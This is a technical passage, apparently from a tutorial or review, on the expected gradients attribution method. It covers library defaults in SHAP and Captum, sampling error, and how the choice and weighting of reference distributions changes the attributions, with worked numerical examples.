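Most users will run expected gradients through a software library, whose default settings determine the size of the sampling error. SHAP, a Python library written mainly by the method's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, offers it as GradientExplainer. The user supplies the background set, and the program makes 200 draws per input by default, in batches of 50.

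e0hyl, in *背景知识*, a blog post, goes through SHAP's source code. The loop matches the algorithm above, with one random reference and one random α per draw, followed by an average. It can also add random noise to the input before each draw, although the setting for this, local_smoothing, is zero by default.

Turning the noise on changes the quantity that the program estimates, because each draw then starts from a noisy copy of the input. The attributions sum to the average prediction for the noisy copies, rather than the prediction for the actual input, minus the mean prediction. In the earlier blood sugar model, risk was ((x − 100)/20)², and a patient at 100 had an attribution of about −0.67. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 raises the average risk around that patient from 0 to 0.25, so with more draws the estimate converges to about −0.42 instead of −0.67.

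SHAP's documentation lists a seed that controls the choice of references, the interpolation and the noise. It also lists an option called return_variances but does not specify whether the returned values are variances of single draws or of the average, so users should check this before taking a square root.

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, calls its version GradientShap, which its *algorithms comparison matrix* describes as based on expected gradients. GradientShap defaults to 5 draws per input. For x₁ in the product example, that gives a standard error of about 0.34 on an attribution of 0.5. Half of the references contribute nothing to x₁'s attribution, so about 3% of runs (1 in 32) would return exactly zero. SHAP defaults to 200 draws, so a comparison of the two libraries at their defaults mostly reflects the difference in the number of draws.

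Captum describes the added noise as part of the method, but the noise's default standard deviation is also zero. The example on the library's PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, sets it to 0.09 and makes 4 draws, with random numbers very close to zero as references. The example in Captum's own documentation uses random noise images. Anyone who copies these examples gets an average over artificial references. To compare a prediction with the training data, the user has to pass in training examples. The name Gradient SHAP doesn't guarantee that a method uses such references either, since another library, InterpretDL, describes its Gradient SHAP only as averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input.

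Another Captum setting, multiply_by_inputs, is on by default. Switching it off removes the factor x_i − x′_i, so the program returns average slopes instead of attributions.

Captum can also return a "convergence delta", which it describes as a possible proxy for the accuracy of the approximation. This is the completeness gap for each draw, comparing the draw's total with the prediction minus the prediction for that draw's reference. A single delta is not very informative, because it can be large even when the calculation is correct. In the product example, a draw with the reference (1, 3) and α = 0.9 has a total of −5.4, while the difference in output is −3.

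The average of the deltas is more useful, but it measures only part of the error. It compares the estimate with the mean prediction over the references that the program drew, so it cannot show whether those references are representative of D. In a linear model, every delta is exactly zero, even if all five references are extreme cases.

Captum's *attribution algorithms* lists the assumptions that the features are independent and that the explanation model is linear between the inputs and the references. Both concern whether the results approximate SHAP values, which are based on Shapley values. The sampling algorithm converges to expected gradients even if neither assumption holds.

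### Getting more accuracy from the same number of gradients

Stratified sampling is one way to improve the estimate with little extra computation. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) defines it as dividing the range of a random variable into separate regions, sampling each region, and combining the results in proportion to the regions' probabilities. For α, a program can divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal intervals and draw one value from each, using a new random reference for each draw. The estimate stays unbiased, and the values of α can no longer bunch together by chance.

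This helps more when the slope changes in the same way along all lines. In the product example with 200 draws, it lowers the standard error for x₁ only from 0.054 to about 0.050, because most of the variance comes from the references. The gain would be much larger if every line were steep in the same place.

*Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) tested stratified sampling on a related problem. Diffusion models generate images or video by removing noise over many timesteps, and the experiment averaged gradients over random timesteps to rank training examples by their influence on an output. Stratified timesteps always beat uniform ones for the same amount of computation. With 64 to 256 timesteps, stratifying helped more than doubling the computation. The timestep is comparable to α, but nothing in that experiment corresponds to V_ref, so expected gradients may well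 gain less from stratification.

Reducing V_ref requires more representative references. A program could stratify the references too, for example by drawing from each class in proportion to its share of D. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random background set with one selected by kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small subset whose distribution is close to that of the full dataset. It selects about √n of n examples, so MNIST's 60,000 images would give a background set of about 245.

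They tested kernel thinning on over 50 datasets with four explanation methods, including expected gradients. It often matched the error of random sampling with a half to a third as many samples, while picking typical examples by clustering often did worse. They also warn that errors from random background sets can change which features rank as most important.

The theory behind their result fits expected gradients less well than the other methods. Their bound limits how much a model's average output can change when the selected subset replaces the full data. But expected gradients depends on the model's slopes at points between the references and the input, and two functions with similar outputs can have very different slopes. The support for using kernel thinning here therefore comes from the experiments.

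Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, promise a larger gain. They draw references only from the straight line between one starting reference and the input, and prove that the average over these references equals a single weighted integral along that line. With uniform draws, the weight at each point is simply α:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

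A program can compute this with m evenly spaced points and no random draws. For smooth models, the error then falls in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for random sampling.

This method is faster because it estimates a different quantity from expected gradients. Its references all lie on one line, so the result again depends on the starting reference, and features that match that reference are again forced to have zero attribution. The method therefore can't replace expected gradients for someone who wants a comparison with the training data.

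Kamalov and colleagues also prove that, if the gradients contain independent random noise, their method has a third of the variance of integrated gradients. They confirm this on three functions of three variables with artificial noise. However, the weight α shrinks the attributions along with the noise. In a linear model, it halves every attribution, but cutting the variance to a third only reduces the noise's standard deviation to 58%, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attributions than in integrated gradients.

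## Choosing the distribution of references

The calculations so far take D as given, but somebody has to choose it. In the Methods section of their 2021 paper, Erion and colleagues write that expected gradients "avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline". In 2020, three of these five researchers had asked in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* whether choosing D instead of x′ had "simply postponed the problem".

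### Removed or postponed?

Expected gradients still leaves a choice of reference, since a D with all its weight on one input turns it back into integrated gradients. Erion and colleagues point this out, and add that the best distribution depends on the problem. Their claim can therefore only be that the choice is no longer arbitrary, because they think the training set has a justification that a black image lacks.

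*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains why references can be drawn from the training data. Supervised learning already assumes that training examples and future inputs come from the same distribution. Someone who doesn't know a patient's blood sugar would expect a value like those of other patients, with common values more likely than rare ones, rather than 0. The training examples come from that distribution, so they can represent an unknown value without any new assumption.

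This is a good reason to prefer training data to zeros, but it doesn't settle which comparison the user wants. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that averaging Shapley values over references explains why the model made this prediction rather than the ones it makes for the references. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) warns against reading this as a comparison with one typical case, because there may be no case with the average prediction. For example, if a model gives half the patients a risk near 0 and the other half a risk near 1, the average is 0.5, but no patient has a predicted risk close to that.

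Researchers who work on Shapley values also treat the choice as open. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) calls the reference distribution the "trickiest component to evaluate", and Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, trace much of the difficulty of approximating SHAP values to the choice of a feature distribution. Using a distribution therefore replaces one choice with another, but the new choice is much easier to discuss than whether a vector of zeros represents "no information". A hospital can state that it compared a patient with everyone it admitted last year, and a colleague can object that it should have used only the over-75s.

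### What the training data brings with it

The training set is a convenient default because it needs no extra data and every reference is a real input. But the attributions then depend on which examples are in the dataset, so they can change even if the model stays the same.

Merrick and Taly give the example of a system that recommends job applicants to a removals firm. It recommends only men who lift well, so if sex and lifting ability are each coded 0 or 1, its output is their product. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1. If the reference is a man who doesn't lift well, lifting gets an attribution of 1 and sex gets 0. If the reference is a woman who doesn't lift well, each feature gets 0.5, and if it is another man who lifts well, both get 0. Averaging over the data, expected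 gradients gives lifting 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 and sex 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Merrick and Taly report the same values for KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values.

The model treats its two features identically. Sex gets a tenth of the credit only because 90% of the applicants are men, so most references have the same value for sex as the input. Someone auditing the system for discrimination could conclude from the 0.05 that sex hardly matters. If all four combinations of the features are equally common among the references, each feature gets 0.375.

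The class balance of the references also changes the sum of the attributions. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and a model's mean prediction over them is 0.01. With references drawn from these patients, the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.95 sum to 0.94. Developers often balance their training data artificially. If the references come from a balanced set with a mean prediction of 0.5, the attributions for the same patient and model sum to 0.45.

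A single outlier among the references can reverse the sign of an attribution. If a model is linear in blood sugar and the 1,000 reference patients have a mean of 100, a patient at 105 is 5 above the mean. If someone types 10,000 for a reference patient whose value was 100, the mean rises to 109.9, and the patient at 105 is now 4.9 below it. Random sampling makes the effect vary between runs. With 200 draws, about 18% of runs include the faulty record, and a single appearance raises the sample mean by 49.5. Checking the references for such errors is worthwhile even if they did little harm to the model.

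### One class or one subgroup

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing references to suit the contrastive question being asked, and shows a case where training-set references make a feature look "protective" against rejection. Suppose a bank turns down an applicant who earns 30,000. Income counts in the applicant's favour if the references are all applicants, who earn 25,000 on average, but against the applicant if they are accepted applicants, who earn 40,000 on average. Both results are correct, but the second is more useful to someone who wants to know why other people got the loan.

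References can also be restricted to one class of images. To find out why a network read a digit as a seven rather than a one, Erion and colleagues suggest drawing references only from the training images labelled "one". The attributions then sum to the network's "seven" score for the digit minus its average "seven" score for the images of ones.

They also suggest comparing an 80-year-old patient with other 80-year-olds, since otherwise age and the features correlated with it could get the largest attributions just because the patient is old. The table below calculates the attributions for a linear risk score, where each one is the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the mean of the references.

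| Feature | Coefficient | Patient | Mean of all patients | Attribution against all patients | Mean of 80-year-olds | Attribution against 80-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 0.5 | 80 | 50 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 0.2 | 170 | 130 | 8 | 145 | 5 |
| Exercise (hours per week) | −2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Sum | | | | 25 | | 1 |

Age is the top feature when the references are drawn from all patients, but its attribution drops to zero when they are drawn from people of the same age, and blood pressure becomes the top feature. The attribution for exercise changes sign, because three hours a week is less than the average patient does but a lot for an 80-year-old. It therefore raises the score relative to all patients and lowers it relative to the age group. The patient's score is 25 points above the average for all patients but only 1 point above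 the average for the age group.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* reports a similar pattern in real data, for a network that uses a US health survey to predict death within fifteen years. With references from the whole sample, the attributions for a 74-year-old man emphasized age and sex most. With older men as references, the effect of sex disappeared, that of age shrank, and that of physical activity grew, because he was active for his age group. To avoid picking subgroups by hand, the paper uses a clustering algorithm to group people by age and sex. It recommends clustering on meaningful features that people can't change, which suits a patient looking for ways to lower a risk.

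Comparing 80-year-olds only with each other is a poor way to audit a model for age discrimination, because age would get zero attribution. Narrow subgroups also leave few references. If a dataset contains only twelve people aged 80, one unusual person among them makes up a twelfth of the reference distribution D.

### References made to order

Training images from another class often differ from the input in many irrelevant ways, such as background and position. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) therefore generates a reference for each input with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The reference should look realistic, be assigned to the target class by the classifier, and be as close as possible to the input. To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator keeps the C-shaped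 stroke that both digits share, erases the top right, and closes the lower loop.

Shih and colleagues adapt StarGAN, an existing image generator, to produce the references. They use the classifier being explained to determine the class of each generated image, so the references depend on that classifier. They also penalise the generator for every pixel it changes. Without this penalty, it could turn a red digit green, and the colour would receive credit even though it is unrelated to the label.

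Features that the input shares with the generated reference get zero attribution by design. A zero means that the generator left that pixel unchanged, whereas a black reference gives black pixels zero attribution only because of the colour chosen. The user therefore has to trust the generator, since its output determines which differences are explained.

Shih and colleagues tested the method on photographs with objects pasted onto background scenes, where the part that distinguishes two classes is known. They divided the average size of the attributions in the shared part by the average size in the distinguishing part, so lower is better. Integrated gradients scored 1.591 with an all-zero reference and 0.747 with generated references. Expected gradients, with references drawn only from the target class, scored 0.846, so restricting D to that class came fairly close to the result with generated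 references without any extra training.

Shih and colleagues also object to averaging over training images because objects appear in different places, so the average image is often close to a uniform one. This objection applies better to a linear model than to a deep network, where expected gradients differs from integrated gradients with the average image as the reference. Their objection to unrelated backgrounds is stronger. However, the quality of generated references depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class, the image size and the difficulty of the task, and Shih and colleagues leave open how to explain one class against all the others at once.

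### Noise as a reference

Uniform noise sets each pixel to a random value, with every value in the valid range equally likely, so a photograph is compared with static. Because these references don't depend on the make-up of any dataset, the two features in the hiring example got equal credit. Merrick and Taly warn, however, that a uniform distribution can put so much weight on irrelevant extremes that it hides the model's behaviour on realistic inputs.

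For tabular data, the user also has to choose the range from which references are drawn. In a linear model, only the middle of the range matters. If the range for blood sugar is 0 to 600, the middle is 300, so a diabetic patient at 200 counts as having low blood sugar. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how large the effect can be for a linear model with four features and a prediction of 10. With zeros as the reference, the attributions were 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 random points between 0 and 10, all four were negative, from −0.93 to −3.85. The paper finds the first set more intuitive, but acknowledges that choosing zeros relied on knowing how the model worked.

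Gaussian noise around the input is a very different choice because its references move with the input. Each one is x′ = x + ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independent for every feature. The change from reference to input is then x − x′ = −ε, and the interpolation point is x + ε − αε = x + (1 − α)ε. Substituting both into the definition of expected gradients gives

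$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\alpha}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* omits the minus sign from this formula, which reverses the sign of every attribution. Its maps show absolute values, so the error would not be visible in them.

The formula resembles SmoothGrad, a method that makes attribution maps less noisy by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. In the version that multiplies gradients by the input, SmoothGrad computes

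$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

SmoothGrad multiplies the slope by the whole noisy feature value, while expected gradients multiplies it by the change from reference to input. SmoothGrad also takes the slope only at the noisy copy, where α = 0, while expected gradients takes it at random points along the line from reference to input.

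The first difference is large even in a linear model. For a feature with coefficient w_i, SmoothGrad gives w_i x_i, as if the reference were zero. Expected gradients gives 0 for every feature because the references are centred on the input. For f(x) = x² with x = 3 and σ = 1, SmoothGrad gives 20, although the output is 9. Expected gradients gives −1, which is the output minus 10, the average output over the references.

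For a smooth model and small σ, one can work out what the Gaussian choice measures. The slope at the interpolation point is approximately the slope at x plus a correction proportional to (1 − α)ε. The slope at x is constant and its product with −ε averages to zero, so only the correction remains:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

This is the model's curvature, meaning how fast its slope changes. A patient whose risk rises steadily with blood sugar gets an attribution of roughly zero for blood sugar, while a patient at the bottom of a U-shaped risk curve gets a negative one. Few people who ask why a patient is at risk want to know the curvature. In images, clipping the noise to the pixel range changes the result further, since all references for a black pixel are then brighter than the pixel.

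*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that SmoothGrad's maps may look smooth because independent noise breaks up the correlations between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't rely on just one of them. A smooth map is easier to read, but that doesn't make it a better answer to the user's question.

One can also keep real references but limit how far from the input points are sampled. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, call the whole dataset "only one possible domain" for an explanation. They draw lines from the input towards 100 reference images and sample points only within a chosen radius of the input. Radii of 1, 500 and 2,000 give noticeably different maps. They describe expected gradients as a special case of their formula, but the formula omits the factor x_i − x′_i, so it does not satisfy completeness.

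### Can a better single image do the job?

Using a single reference takes less computation than averaging over many, but a black image fails in this role because it matches black pixels. A blurred copy of the input lacks detail in a way people recognise as missing information, but blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. The interior of a plain object therefore gets little credit, and its edges get a lot.

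The maximum-distance image sets each pixel to whichever end of its range is further from its input value. On a scale from 0 to 255, every pixel then differs from its reference by at least 127.5, so no pixel is forced to have zero attribution. However, the reference is a crude negative of the input with the outline of the object still visible, so it hardly represents missing information.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, instead uses the model to define missing information. The reference is the input that gives the network's output probabilities the highest entropy, meaning they are spread as evenly as possible across the classes. Tan finds this input by gradient ascent. On small synthetic tables where Tan knew which features determined the label, the references that gave the most accurate attributions were close to this input. In Tan's own ablation test,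 the maximum entropy reference scored highest on one network, but a blurred image did slightly better on another.

However, the prediction at which a model is most undecided can differ from the one it should make with no information about the input. If a disease affects 1% of patients, the neutral prediction for an unknown patient is 1%, but a two-class model is most undecided at 50%. With a reference at 50%, the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would sum to −20 percentage points, which would make the patient look unusually healthy. Many inputs can also produce a prediction of exactly 50%, and the one that gradient ascent finds depends on the starting point, which still has to be chosen.

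*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* (2021) proposes learning a separate reference value for each feature. On a German credit dataset, the resulting attributions resembled those of methods with varying references, whereas using zeros or means as references usually gave conflicting results. So a good single reference may sometimes approximate the average over many, but finding it requires a separate optimisation.

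### DNA and text

A DNA sequence is usually encoded as four numbers per position, one for each base, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the other three. An all-zero reference has no base at any position, which doesn't happen in a real sequence. It also makes the attributions of the three absent bases zero. If a real reference sequence has a C where the input has an A, the change is +1 for A and −1 for C, so both can have nonzero attributions. Adding up the four attributions gives one number for the position. The interpolation points are still unrealistic, since a position can't be 30% A and 70% C.

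The references can be other sequences of the same length from the training data, in which case the attributions explain why the network scores the input differently from the rest. They can also be many shuffled copies of the input. Shuffling keeps the number of each base the same, so the attributions reflect the order of the bases rather than the overall composition. If a network responds only to a high share of G and C, the attributions will sum to zero with shuffled references, but training sequences can reveal the dependence.

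For text, Merrick and Taly mention an empty string as a possible reference for a sentiment model. The zero embedding plays a similar role in integrated gradients. One can also average over training texts, cut or padded to the length of the input, but the texts are then compared position by position. The fifth word of a film review is compared with the fifth word of an unrelated review, and its attribution depends on the difference between the two embeddings and is summed over their dimensions.

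Padding also makes the meaning of an attribution depend on the word's position in the text. If most references are shorter than the input, early words are compared with other words, while late words are compared mainly with padding. Drawing only references with the same number of tokens (the words or word pieces that the model processes) as the input avoids this.

With a language model, it is often easier to create references by editing the prompt. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the references could be the same sentence with Italy, Spain or Japan in place of France, provided each name has the same number of tokens. The other words are the same in the prompt and the references, so they get zero attribution, and the country gets the whole difference in the score for "Paris" between the prompt and the references. To test whether "capital" matters, one would have to vary that word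 instead, for example by replacing it with "currency" or "language".

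## Giving some references more weight than others

Drawing references from a single class or age group amounts to giving all other training examples a weight of zero. Some newer methods instead compute a separate weight for each reference:

$$A_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x^{(k)}\big), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k = 1$$

If every w_k is 1/n, this is expected gradients with the training set as D.

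The objection to equal weights is that some comparisons are more useful than others. With equal weights, for example, a photograph of a lorry counts as much as one of a wolf when explaining a photograph of a dog. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, argue that a large share of unsuitable references can skew the average badly. Sometimes the field of application suggests better references. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events, the ordinary collisions that physicists want to tell apart from a signal, gave more meaningful attributions than a reference of zeros.

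Equal weights make each kind of input count in proportion to how often it occurs in the data, without assuming that all training examples are equally useful. Any other set of weights gives a different reference distribution D. The weighted methods add a rule for choosing D, and the rules proposed so far favour very different references.

### Weights from a masking test

Tran and colleagues judge a reference by the attributions it produces for the image at hand. For each reference, their program does the following:

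1. It runs integrated gradients from that reference to the image.
2. It masks the pixels with the highest attributions, replacing them with zero or another neutral value.
3. It finds how many pixels it has to mask before the model's output falls to half its original value.
4. It gives the reference a weight proportional to 1 divided by that number.

If three references need 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 masked pixels, their weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. A low count means that the reference led to a ranking with influential pixels near the top. The program finds the count by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which takes about 16 runs of the model for an image of 50,000 pixels. (The printed algorithm has the direction of this search reversed, so it masks more pixels when it has already masked too many.)

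The paper's formula for the score doesn't match this procedure. It defines the score as the size of the smallest set of pixels, chosen in any way, that halves the output when masked. That number depends on the image and the model but not on the reference, so every reference would get the same weight. The scores differ between references only because the algorithm masks pixels in the order of each reference's attributions.

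The paper also claims that any feature that influences the output gets a non-zero attribution. The earlier example f(x) = x, with the input 1 and the references 0 and 2, is a counterexample. There is only one feature to mask, so both references get the same weight, and their attributions of 1 and −1 cancel. The paper also claims that the weighted average always has a lower variance than expected gradients. The proof assumes that the weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each reference's attributions, which is most of what it needed to show. It also assumes that both methods give the same attribution on average, in which case equal weights wouldn't skew the attributions.

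The experiments used photographs from ImageNet and COCO that the networks had classified correctly, with five to ten references per image. Tran and colleagues report two scores. The deletion score is the average probability the network gives the correct class as the program masks the pixels, from none to all, starting with the highest attributions, so lower is better. The overlap score measures how many of the highest-ranked pixels lie inside an outline of the object, so higher is better.

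| Network | Deletion, expected gradients | Deletion, weighted | Overlap, expected gradients | Overlap, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.082 | 0.062 | 0.418 | 0.461 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.418 | 0.461 |
| ResNet50 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.390 | 0.447 |
| ResNet101 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.391 | 0.458 |
| VGG16 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| VGG19 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.427 | 0.457 |

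The weighted method did better on every network, with reported gains of 24% to 35% on deletion and 10% to 17% on overlap. All the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper reports a 15% gain in overlap for VGG19, but its own averages differ by only 7%.

The deletion gains are hard to interpret because the weights come from the same kind of test. The program sets them by masking the highest-ranked pixels and favouring references for which the output falls quickly, and a quick fall under the same masking also improves the deletion score. Expected gradients was not tuned this way, and a method tuned on one point of a curve should do well on the area under that curve, whether or not its attributions describe the model better.

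The overlap score doesn't have this problem, since the weighting doesn't use the outlines. It is the better evidence that the weights do something useful, but it is high for attributions on the object even when the network relied on the background. The experiment also averaged over only five to ten references, so the results depend heavily on which ones were drawn, and we can't tell from it whether the weights would still help with the 200 that Erion and colleagues used.

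Tran and colleagues also tried dropping the references that needed the most masked pixels. The deletion score barely changed, going from 0.0620 to 0.0617 on DenseNet121 and from 0.0373 to 0.0365 on ResNet101. In a separate test, the score was best after they removed three references and had worsened by the fifth. They say dropping references reduces computation by 40% to 50%, but the program has to run integrated gradients from a reference before it can score it, so it has already done most of the computation for any reference it drops.

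### References near the input

An earlier method, published in 2023, picks references for which the model's output is similar to its output for the input. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues object that integrated gradients can combine gradients from regions where the model behaves differently. Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a reference of zeros, the attributions are 2.5 and 3.5 for the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 for (4, 4). The order of the two features changes even though the coefficients are 3 and 1 at both inputs.

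The attributions correctly account for the change from zero, because x₂ matters more on the first part of the line. But someone who wants to know how the model treats inputs like this one may prefer references from the same region. To find such references, Yang and colleagues run all the training images through the network and cluster the outputs. They then split the input's cluster into smaller groups, take the most central image from each group as a reference, and weight it by the group's share of the cluster.

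They compared this with expected gradients on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using 20 references and one gradient per reference for both methods. In an insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels first and gives a higher score when the output rises quickly, their method scored 0.487 against 0.443 on VGG-16 and 0.547 against 0.526 on ResNet-34. Deletion scores were nearly equal, at 0.175 against 0.180 on VGG-16 and 0.257 against 0.259 on ResNet-34. On a score that combines insertion and deletion, their method did better on ResNet-34 with 5 references than expected gradients did with 20.

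Some of this gain may come from lower sampling error, since central images represent a cluster better than random ones do, and 20 random draws are few for ImageNet. Expected gradients improved with more draws. Yang and colleagues say this is because more draws are more likely to include an image near the input, but a larger sample also reduces the random error in any average.

References near the input also tend to leave a smaller difference in output to attribute. If the model's output for every reference is close to its output for the input, completeness makes the attributions sum to almost zero. Saturation is also more likely to return. Yang and colleagues limit both problems by using very large clusters. They divide a dataset with 1,000 categories into only 9 clusters for VGG-16 and 7 for ResNet-34. Smaller clusters would match their argument more closely but would reduce the difference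 in output.

### References with a neutral prediction

The working paper *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite. For a patient with a predicted risk of 90%, the clustering method would pick other high-risk patients as references, while canonical integrated gradients would pick patients whose predicted risk is close to average.

Hentschel starts from the view that an attribution should explain why the model made this prediction instead of the neutral prediction, the one it would make with no information about the case. In regression, the neutral prediction f₀ is the mean outcome. In classification, it is the share of each class, which Hentschel converts to logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step.

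Many different inputs can produce the neutral prediction. One patient may have an average risk because every measurement is average, another because high blood pressure offsets young age. Hentschel therefore uses the distribution of the data among inputs for which the model predicts exactly f₀:

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\;\big|\;F(x') = f_0\big]$$

With continuous predictions, hardly any training example will match f₀ exactly, so the method weights examples by how close they come. For training example k, let r_k = F(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − f₀ be the gap between its prediction and the neutral one. The preliminary weight is

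$$q_k = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (r_k/\tau)^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (r_j/\tau)^2\big)}$$

The bandwidth τ sets how quickly the weights decrease as the gap grows. An example with a gap of τ gets 61% of the weight of an exactly neutral one, and an example with a gap of 3τ gets about 1%. Hentschel sets τ to a low percentile of the gaps' absolute values, such as the fifth.

The average prediction under these weights is usually close to f₀ but not equal to it. A second step makes the smallest correction that closes the gap, measured by the squared change in each weight relative to its size. With μ as the weighted mean of the gaps and σ² as their weighted variance, the corrected weights are

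$$w_k = q_k\left(1 - \frac{\mu\,(r_k - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the average is too high, this moves weight from examples with high predictions to those with low ones. The formula can produce negative weights, and setting those to zero would shift the average again. When any weights are negative, the program instead solves the same problem numerically, with the weights constrained to be non-negative.

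Suppose a model predicts the length of hospital stays, the mean stay is 10 days, and there are four reference patients. Setting τ to 2 days for illustration gives the following weights.

| Predicted stay (days) | Gap | Equal weight | Preliminary weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.419 | 0.381 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.214 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
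| Weighted mean prediction | | 11.75 | 10.45 | 10.00 |

The patient with a predicted stay of 16 days now has almost no weight as a reference, and the attributions for any other patient now sum to that patient's predicted stay minus 10 days.

For an audit that has to show one concrete reference, Hentschel suggests the neutral input closest to the average input, but warns that it may not look like any real case. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same choice of references to Shapley values.

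### Where the weighting has little effect

The method needs training examples with nearly neutral predictions. In Merrick and Taly's hiring example, the model's output is 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the rest. The mean output is 0.5, and every applicant's output differs from it by 0.5. All the references therefore get the same weight, so the method reduces to expected gradients and the attribution to sex stays at 0.05.

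A related problem arises in models with many classes, because an example has to be neutral for all of them at once, and few are. Hentschel shows that the best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(q+4)), where n is the amount of data and q is 1 for regression and one less than the number of classes for classification. In regression, a million times more data would narrow the bandwidth by about 94%. With 1,000 classes, the same increase would narrow it by only about 1.4%, so the weights would hardly become more selective.

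Hentschel writes that the method inherits the axioms of integrated gradients. It does inherit completeness, but generally not linearity, because its weights depend on the model. A model that averages two networks' scores has its own set of near-neutral examples, so its attributions may not be the average of the two networks' attributions. Tran and colleagues' method and Yang and colleagues' method lose linearity for the same reason. Retraining can also change which references count, so a feature's attribution may change even if the model uses that feature in the same way. With expected gradients and a fixed D, the references stay the same.

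### Is expected gradients biased?

Hentschel compares the methods on the model f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The mean prediction is 2, so that is the neutral prediction. Each feature has its own term, which makes the attributions easy to calculate. Against a reference (r₁, r₂), they are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1-1)^2 - (r_1-1)^2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = x_2 - r_2$$

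Over all references, (r₁ − 1)² averages 2 and r₂ averages 0. Among neutral references, they average about 1.56 and 0.44. This is because most values of x₁ lie near 0, where (x₁ − 1)² is about 1, so the prediction is 2 only if x₂ is also about 1.

The input (0, 0), for example, has a prediction of 1, so its attributions have to sum to −1. Expected gradients gives −1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while canonical integrated gradients gives −0.56 to x₁ and −0.44 to x₂. For every input, canonical integrated gradients gives x₁ 0.44 more and x₂ 0.44 less than expected gradients does, so the total is the same. Over a million inputs, the attributions to both features average about 0 under expected gradients, but 0.44 for x₁ and −0.44 for x₂ under canonical integrated gradients.

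Hentschel calls this shift an "asymptotic bias" of expected gradients, because a larger sample doesn't remove it. Calling it a bias assumes that the attribution against neutral references is the true value. If expected gradients were taken as the true value instead, canonical integrated gradients would be biased, with the signs reversed. Hentschel acknowledges that expected gradients measures something different, namely how the prediction differs from the one for a randomly drawn input. The example therefore shows that the two methods' attributions differ, but not which one a user should choose.

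The neutral prediction doesn't settle that either. In this example the references' predictions average 2, so the expected gradients attributions also sum to f(x) − 2. Hentschel's method also requires each reference to be neutral on its own, and justifies this by describing such inputs as ones "the model itself treats as uninformative". But an input can have an average prediction because the effects of informative features cancel, as with the young patient with high blood pressure. The requirement also makes x₁ determine x₂ exactly among the references, although the two are independent in the data. For the input (0, 0), x₂ is exactly average but still gets an attribution of −0.44, which a user could easily misread as a sign that its value is unusually low.

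The stronger argument for neutral references is that the attributions vary less from one reference to the next. The variances of the two attributions over the references add up to 7 for expected gradients and 1.83 for neutral references, a ratio of 3.83. The attributions have the same sum for every neutral reference, so only the split between the features varies. If the program computes each integral exactly, getting the combined standard error of both features down to 0.1 takes 700 random references or 183 neutral ones. This helps someone who wants the comparison with neutral references, but it doesn't give a more precise estimate of expected gradients.

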